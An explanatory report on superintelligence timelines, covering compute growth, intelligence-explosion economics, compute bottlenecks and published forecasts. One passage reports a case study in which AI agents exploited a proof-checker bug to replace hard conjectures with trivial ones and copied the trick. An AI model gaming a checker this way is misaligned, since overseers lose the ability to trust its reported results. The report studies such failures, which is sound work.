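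Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth came from this easy range. Outside it, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, so the finding gives less reason to doubt the progress from 5 hours to a week.

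The strongest challenge comes from data on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark extrapolations with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real tasks, which works out at about 12 minutes. That gap is about seven doublings, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, the gap will take much longer than two years to close.

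An 80% horizon on real tasks can mislead too. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff attempt are impossible, no AI can succeed at 80% of the total. Four months is also a short period for estimating a growth rate. But these figures are more relevant to when AI could take over the work of a lab than those from METR's tidier tasks.

### OpenAI's larger spending plans

OpenAI's planned spending on computing has also grown. The September 2025 forecast in the model was $350 billion. OpenAI gave investors a figure of $600 billion in February 2026 and raised it to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026), also from July, gives a lower total of $750 billion.

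A bigger total doesn't rule out a slowdown, because the model depends on how fast spending grows each year. Suppose the $856 billion covers 2026 to 2030, starting from the $50 billion planned for 2026. After tripling in 2026, spending would then have to grow about 1.65-fold a year. If a dollar also bought 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.3-fold a year. The same calculation with the February total gives 2.0-fold, so the larger plan makes the slowdown milder. These totals include the cost of serving customers, and research compute could grow faster or slower than the rest.

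### Why the growth rate matters more than Q

A proportional error in the growth rate changes the estimated wait more than the same error in how much compute superintelligence would need, which people argue about a great deal. Halving *g* doubles the wait, whatever Q is, while doubling Q adds only ln(2) ÷ *g*, which is about three months at the fast rate.

| Change to the fast case at Q = 100 | Wait |
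|---|---|
| None | 1.7 years |
| Q is twice as large | 2.0 years |
| Q is ten times as large | 2.6 years |
| *g* is half as large | 3.5 years |
| Q is 100 times as large | 3.5 years |

Q still matters, because reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of 100 or more, whereas an error of a factor of two in the growth rate would be large. At Q = 100, a hundredfold error in Q has the same effect as a twofold error in the growth rate.

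Uncertainty about the growth rate alone makes the wait uncertain. The 3.5-fold algorithmic gain in the examples is an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, the wait over that range is 0.9 to 2.2 years at Q = 100 and 1.8 to 4.5 years at Q = 10,000.

Data that OpenAI released in November 2026 could mean that progress is now much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

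The anonymous forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied all the research it had saved up. If so, the jump would be a one-off gain, which divides Q once in the formula and leaves *g* unchanged. A tenfold gain would bring superintelligence forward by about 10 months at the fast rate. A lasting doubling of *g* would instead halve the wait, saving 10 months at Q = 100 and 21 months at Q = 10,000.

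Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of AI ability, the ECI and the MCI, have so far stayed on trend despite the abrupt change in the loss data. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A model that predicts text better may therefore gain less from reasoning at length, so a sudden fall in loss need not bring an equally sudden rise in the finished system's abilities.

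## Ask whether AI can get round a shortage of compute

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of delays treats compute as the only limit on research. That would be too pessimistic if AI could take over the research and find ways to need fewer chips. The resulting software intelligence explosion would work like this:

1. AI systems do the work of AI researchers.
2. They find a method that gets the same result with less compute.
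3. The lab uses the saving to run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips.
4. This stronger workforce looks for the next improvement.

Suppose a lab's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers, and a new method halves the compute that each one needs. The lab can now run 20,000. If each halving takes twice as much work as the last, the larger group will find the next one in the same time, and progress will stay steady. If each takes less than twice the work, the halvings will come faster and faster. If each takes more, progress will slow down even though AI is doing all the research.

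Automating research is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably start one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

### The objection from experiments

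Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone which training method is best, so they have to train models and compare them. These experiments already take most of a lab's research compute. So even a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results if they had no extra chips.

Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of each input. One common version is:

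speed = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here speed is the pace of algorithmic progress, and all three quantities are multiples of their present level. The value of ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a lab minimising its costs will raise its ratio of labour to compute by 2% when the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is 0.5, the lab will raise the ratio by only 0.5%, because extra researchers are little use without extra chips.

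For example, a lab might get 100 times as much research labour but have the same amount of compute, and ρ might be −0.4 (an elasticity of about 0.7).

1. Compute is unchanged, so its term is 1. For labour, 100^−0.4 is about 0.16.
2. The average of the two is 0.58.
3. Raising 0.58 to the power of 1 ÷ −0.4, or −2.5, gives 3.9.

Research would go 3.9 times as fast. The result is very different at other elasticities:

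| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Highest speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that an explosion would stop before algorithms became even ten times more efficient. Their argument uses an elasticity of 0.7, which is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing.

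A limit on the speed of research doesn't by itself limit how far algorithms can improve. If algorithms normally improve 3.5-fold a year, a year at 3.9 times that speed would make them about 130 times more efficient, more than enough for Q = 100. But this assumes that improvements don't get harder to find. If each doubling of efficiency made the next percentage gain twice as hard, the same year would bring only a sixfold improvement. Anyone who cites a low elasticity, or dismisses one, therefore also needs a view on how fast improvements get harder to find.

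### Davidson's reply

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson gives seven reasons to doubt the comparison with manufacturing. Some concern the economic estimates, which are hard to make and usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would increase labour by many factors of ten. Elasticities estimated over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days.

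The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best researcher. These are guesses from a very small survey, but factories have no close equivalent to this effect.

Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and needs compute only to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips, so a fixed supply of chips doesn't fix the number of experiments. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for such experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic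 progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that labs can learn from relatively small experiments, but weaker evidence that they could keep doing so for another factor of 10,000.

Davidson also finds the ceilings in the table implausibly low. A lab with unlimited superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and tune every part of its software, and Davidson thinks this would probably speed up progress at least tenfold. He bases this mostly on intuition and accepts that a sceptic could disagree. Finally, a lab needs only one good route to better AI, so it can choose the one that depends least on compute.

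Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and says the exact value within that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This slightly understates the difference, because with a thousand times the labour, the formula gives a speed of 32 at ρ = 0 but only 10 at ρ = −0.2. He tentatively gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year on existing hardware. He too therefore thinks compute could stop an explosion, though probably only in its later stages.

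Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity inside AI labs in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They compared how four labs' use of researchers and compute changed as the relative prices changed. Researchers and compute substitute well for each other in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that allows for the growing size of frontier models. The answer therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow with frontier models, which is also where Davidson and the sceptics disagree. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see which matters more. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

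### How strong the loop is now

Even without knowing the elasticity, we can estimate whether AI progress currently sustains its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues do this by multiplying three numbers:

- The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. It is about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
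- The second number is how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.
- The third is 6.5, the number of ECI points that AI gains when effective compute grows about 2.7-fold.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, which requires each ECI point to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to meet this condition.

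The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

At 9%, the product is about 0.59. A 1% rise in research effort then adds another 0.59% through better AI, then 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The loop multiplies the benefit of outside inputs, but progress would still slow if those inputs stopped growing.

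This estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole gain came during the last eight points, it was more than 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

A lab can also make up for much of a compute shortage without an explosion. In the slowest case in the delay calculation, physical compute grows twofold a year and algorithms improve 1.9-fold, so effective compute grows less than fourfold a year, down from 14-fold before the slowdown. If the loop made algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast, effective compute would grow about ninefold a year. The ninefold figure is optimistic, because the full effect would take time to build up and 9% may be too high. Even so, a sceptic can be right to doubt an explosion and still overestimate the delay.

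Estimates of the return to research may be too high, because some new methods help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then trains another in 2026 with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the lab had used them with only 10²⁵ FLOP, they might have been only 2.5 times as efficient. The lower figure is the relevant one for a software explosion, because compute hardly grows during one.

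Davidson guesses that the bias is small because labs probably measure progress every few months, so compute has little time to grow between measurements. Near the threshold, though, even a small bias can change the answer. If research inputs triple every year, a 3.3-fold gain implies a return of 1.1, while a 2.5-fold gain implies 0.83. In Davidson's model, where AI has taken over all the research, only the first return leads to an explosion.

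### Other things that could slow the loop

Compute is only one possible obstacle. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists seven and says that nobody yet knows which will matter.

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Labs run out of good new training data | Simulations and data that models generate |
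| Cost and resources | Each step needs more money, chips and energy than the last | Revenue from AI and more efficient methods |
| Limits of today's neural networks | Current designs can't reach AGI | New designs, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | The easy improvements come first | More AI researchers and better-chosen experiments |
| Human concepts | Models trained on human ideas may not form new ones | Learning from direct contact with the world |
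| Evaluation | Labs lack a fast, reliable test of general ability above the human level | Tests that AI creates, or open-ended scientific goals |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits on AI | Competition between companies and between states |

They think the growing difficulty of research may be a minor problem. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a lab could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work. But this comparison covers only thinking. The extra AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments, and would use chips that could have run some of them.

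The evaluation problem is more serious, because a loop that improves the wrong thing can look like rapid progress. In one case study, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers but could not stop the cheating, so more research labour would have produced more false proofs.

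AI may also improve only some parts of training. Suppose two stages each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check.

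Labs are already discussing a deliberate slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on pretraining loss, which labs would not cross until they could monitor their models better. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), welcomes shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and says that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But models could still improve in other ways if labs limited only loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that open models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall.

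### Reed's case for practice

Even a successful loop might produce an AI that is superb at AI research but mediocre at other work. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that labs lack practice material for most jobs. A model can learn programming from the code programmers write, but negotiators and company founders mostly leave behind descriptions and advice, which are a poor substitute for examples of the work itself.

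Learning more from each example wouldn't help if there were no examples. Reed doubts that simulations can supply them, because an isolated lab can't tell whether a simulated customer behaves like a real one. Some of the information doesn't exist until real people make choices in a market. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed warns that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known programming benchmark.

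This is a serious objection to the idea that an isolated data centre could produce superintelligence within months, because superintelligence is defined as being able to do nearly all intellectual work. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis does little to answer the objection, since mathematics is also done in text and easy to check. But frontier labs are not isolated, because millions of customers use their models for real work. This gives labs some of the practice that Reed says they need, at least where customers agree to share data. His argument therefore supports gradual progress through wide use, and he does not claim that superintelligence is impossible.

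Some evidence suggests that data matters more than model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If that holds for frontier models, an AI workforce would have to produce better data as well as better algorithms. However, the largest models in the test used 10¹⁹ FLOP, 50 million times less than Grok 4, so the test would understate the value of designs that help only at large scale.

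### What the loss data shows about compute

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss might seem to show that a software explosion has begun. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Nine months at the new pace lowers loss as much as five years at the old one.

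But the chart plots loss against time, so it can't separate better methods from larger training runs, and it doesn't show who found the methods. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This fits gw's backlog explanation, which cites a remark by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that a model from around March 2026 brought together two years of research. gw also suggests that OpenAI had spare compute for larger runs. If it did, the jump partly shows how useful extra compute is.

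The measurement is open to some doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz disagrees, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to help bring a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. This forecast doesn't show how much AI contributed to the fall in 2026.

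Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, so a lab can lead without the largest training run. But it may still need many experiments. The $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025 would pay for about 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation. Small final runs therefore don't rule out the objection that experiments are the real limit.

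Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what models learn later through reinforcement learning. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which also uses a lot of compute. Labs also began to use more compute for inference around that time. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. This could mean that recent progress depends on ample resources, or that labs haven't trained their models for that kind of test.

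### AI at work on research

OpenAI has shown how quickly a lab can assemble a large AI workforce. In September 2026 it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). One agent would have needed about 100 years of nonstop work to put in the same hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the agents contributed less of the central idea. In either case, a computer could check the proof and the agents didn't have to train any models, so the work avoided the compute bottleneck that limits AI research.

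AI systems that do research also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and that growth can't continue for long. The increase suggests that OpenAI finds AI labour more valuable than some of the experiments it could have run instead.

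Anthropic's business plan relies on AI improving AI, and there are signs of progress towards that. Cunningham and colleagues report that each Anthropic engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But engineers estimated that they had become only about four times as productive, and METR estimated that AI abilities were advancing only about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things, but we would expect this pattern if writing code is no longer the slowest part of research.

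AI could ease the compute limit more by choosing better experiments than by writing more code. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. If AI makes similarly good decisions in practice, a lab could learn the same amount from fewer experiments.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) questions METR's view that AI research assistance caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's progress, nostalgebraist points out, roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's similar doubling in late 2025 could therefore be the same one-time benefit of reasoning training, a year later. A second doubling at either lab, without a comparable new training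 method, would be much better evidence of a feedback loop.

Current models also have weaknesses that would matter in an automated lab. When Hong tested six of them on Epoch AI's own work, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard expected of employees and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A lab short of compute couldn't rely on trying many ideas and discarding the failures. It would need better judgement about which ideas to try, and running more copies of the same model wouldn't necessarily provide that.

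## Turn the estimates into dates and check them against forecasts

A single date for superintelligence hides at least two guesses: how much more effective compute it needs, and how fast effective compute will grow. To get a range of dates instead, try several values of each:

1. List the values of Q and of the growth rate *g* that seem possible.
2. Give each value a weight for how likely it is. The weights in each list must add up to 100%.
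3. Divide ln(Q) by *g* for every pair to get the waiting time.
4. Multiply the two weights to get the probability of that pair.
5. Put the pairs in order of date and add up the probabilities. The median is the date at which the total passes 50%.

### A worked range

The probabilities in this example are invented. Q has a 40% chance of being 100 and a 40% chance of being 10,000. The other 20% is the chance that labs lack an essential idea, so that no amount of compute is enough.

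Fast growth (*g* = 2.64, or 14-fold a year) has a weight of 30%, and growth half as fast (*g* = 1.32) has a weight of 50%. The remaining 20% is for slow growth, in which physical compute grows by only 28% a year, as in Burtsev's scenario, and algorithmic progress slows in proportion (*g* = 0.47).

| Q | Growth | Wait from December 2026 | Year | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
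| 100 | Fast | 1.7 years | 2028 | 12% | 12% |
| 100 | Half | 3.5 years | 2030 | 20% | 32% |
| 10,000 | Fast | 3.5 years | 2030 | 12% | 44% |
| 10,000 | Half | 7.0 years | 2033 | 20% | 64% |
| 100 | Crawl | 9.8 years | 2036 | 8% | 72% |
| 10,000 | Crawl | 19.6 years | 2046 | 8% | 80% |
| Compute is not enough | Any | Unknown | No date | 20% | 100% |

The median is 2033, and the middle half of the range runs from 2030 to 2046. Changing one weight, and adjusting the others to keep the total at 100%, gives:

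| Change | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2033 | 2046 |
| Move 20 points from Q = 10,000 to Q = 100 | 2030 | 2030 | 2036 |
| Move 20 points from half speed to a crawl | 2030 | 2036 | 2046 |
| Raise "compute is not enough" from 20% to 40% | 2030 | 2036 | No date |

The early end of the range hardly moves when the weights change, so someone deciding how soon to prepare can get a fairly stable answer even from uncertain weights. The median is much less stable, partly because the example has only five possible years. Using more values of Q and *g* would make the changes smoother.

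With these weights, the average of the three separate waits is 8.5 years at Q = 10,000. Averaging the growth rates first gives a *g* of 1.55 and a wait of only 6 years. This understates the average wait because the crawl adds far more time than fast growth saves.

Multiplying the weights also assumes that Q and growth are unrelated, which may be wrong if a high Q makes fast growth unaffordable. If Q is 10,000 and growth is divided between methods and physical compute as in the fast case, better methods provide a factor of about 80 and physical compute has to grow about 126-fold. At $2 per chip-hour, the final run would then cost about $87 billion, which a leading lab might be able to afford by 2030. But if experiments and other research cost nine times as much as the final run, the whole programme would cost about $870 billion. Anyone who doubts that investors would pay that much should put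 less than 12% on that row.

### Three forecasts of different things

Published forecasts often give dates for different milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give the AI Futures Project's most recent dates, which are among the earliest from any research group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a survey. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026) describes a scenario in which progress slows because industry can't make enough chips. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which means AI building better AI.

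| Forecast | What has to exist | Date | Treatment of constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | Compute growth slows in later years, but nobody slows AI deliberately |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Same |
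| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI: beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Each panellist decides, but AI must cost no more than five times as much as human labour |
| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | Superintelligence that can set off very rapid progress through software alone | By 2050 at the latest | Compute growth slows sharply from about 2032 |

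The same milestone can have two names. In its August 2026 charts, the AI Futures Project labels top-expert-dominating AI "AGI", while some critics of its November forecast call it superintelligence. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses "superintelligence" only for AI *much* better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. By that standard, the forecast for 2027 is about AI a little short of superintelligence.

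### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

The August update, for example, combines several methods to forecast when AI will reach "automated coder", the point at which the leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One method extrapolates time horizons, another uses revenue, and the one the forecasters prefer uses how much AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster weights the methods, and the model combines the results.

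For the speed-up method, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI made coding at the labs twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the method subtracts 1 from each figure and extrapolates from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027.

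All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed what they already believed.

The forecast moved sharply in November. METR found that AI abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI's own contribution was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of that speedup by November below 4%. Among the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The dates were later when the simulations also had to match AI's smaller estimated effect in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

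The model assumes that growth in compute and human research staff will slow. This makes little difference to a forecast for 2027, because the milestone arrives before most of the slowdown. The model leaves out data shortages, which Lifland thinks would push the dates back a bit. The larger omission is deliberate restraint, since the dates assume that labs and governments let AI advance as fast as is technically possible.

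Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the group has read too much into METR's evidence. METR examined how fast one lab was improving its AI, not whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually doubt that it would, for reasons like Reed's about missing practice data.

Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers much more compute for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no extra help from AI. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of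 its researchers than its AI models. OpenAI's researchers estimated that a typical colleague would give up 40% of the team to keep current AI rather than go back to an older model, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

Both surveys ask people to guess about situations they haven't faced. Still, 1.3 and 7 are far enough apart that the choice between them determines whether METR's report justifies moving the forecast by a year or more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes an intermediate view. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

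### The expert panel's median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic. The 2050 median applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. To allow for the chance that it doesn't, multiply by the 80%:

- The experts' 25% date is 2039, so the overall chance of AGI by then is about 20%.
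- By 2050 the chance is about 40%.
- The 75% date is 2065, which gives about 60%.

The overall median is therefore between 2050 and 2065. This range is approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.

The definition of AGI also makes the date later than it would be for ability alone. AI has to do the work for at most five times the cost of human labour, so if an analyst costs $40 an hour, the limit is $200. A model that a lab kept to itself would not count. The panel also had to predict when most of its members would agree that AGI existed, which could be some time after it did. The 2050 date is therefore not an estimate of when a powerful system could exist inside a lab.

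An earlier survey by the same institute shows how easily such questions mislead. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that experts gave rapid AI progress a 23% chance. But the survey had asked what share of panellists would later say that the rapid scenario best matched AI in 2030. Someone who is 90% sure that progress will be slow, and expects most colleagues to recognise this, might answer 10%. Someone who expects rapid progress but thinks most experts will fail to recognise it might give the same answer.

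### Twenty years for industry to grow

The slow-takeoff scenario starts with AI able to automate the building of its successors between 2028 and 2032. It can think quickly but learns slowly, because acquiring a deep new skill requires training another model, which takes weeks or months. Then growth in compute slows:

1. The machines that print chips become too scarce for rapid growth to continue, and from about 2032 labs also lose more and more of their new compute to replacing old chips.
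2. Between 2030 and 2034, AI makes robots useful for most kinds of physical work.
3. Factories switch to making robots, which takes three to five years. By 2034 to 2039, robots can support as much chip production as human industry.
4. Robots build more robots, and their industry doubles every year. Ten doublings multiply its capacity by about 1,000, some time between 2044 and 2050.
5. With 1,000 times as much compute, AI can train new models so quickly that centuries of research take months.

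The scenario resembles the crawl in the worked range, except that growth speeds up again once robots do the building. Its dates depend heavily on the doubling time. If the robot industry doubled every two years, step 4 would take 20 years and finish between 2054 and 2059. Readers of the scenario raised objections that point to earlier dates. They argued that investors would anticipate demand for robots and start building earlier, as they did with data centres, and that chip makers would plan around a foreseeable shortage.

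The dates in the 2040s are an upper bound that assumes nobody invents anything fundamentally better in the meantime. The author gives a 50% chance that takeoff happens by 2032, before the main slowdown. A sceptic who cites 2050 as the author's expected date is about two decades too late. Even the slow scenario has AGI within about six years, followed by a complete transformation of industry, so it gives little support to the idea that not much will happen before superintelligence arrives.

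### The record of past forecasts

Forecasters have often changed their minds. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) found the same pattern in a wider group of forecasters. Only one of them moved towards an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 did. Because forecasts can change this much within a year or so, it makes sense to use a range of dates.

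*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. One of the measures is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters on OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
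| AI 2027 on the largest AI company's annualised revenue | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Todd on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters on the 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI researchers on solving an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 | September 2026 |

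The last forecast, the median from more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, was 28 years too late. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Earlier forecasts were also too late. In 2022, experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI won gold in 2025.

Some forecasts were too optimistic. Todd predicted $225 billion of revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026, which he thinks may be too high. Events that company leaders expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months. Elon Musk missed by more when he suggested in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

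The AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress overall than has occurred, though its revenue figure was too low. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to 75%. The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI go from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

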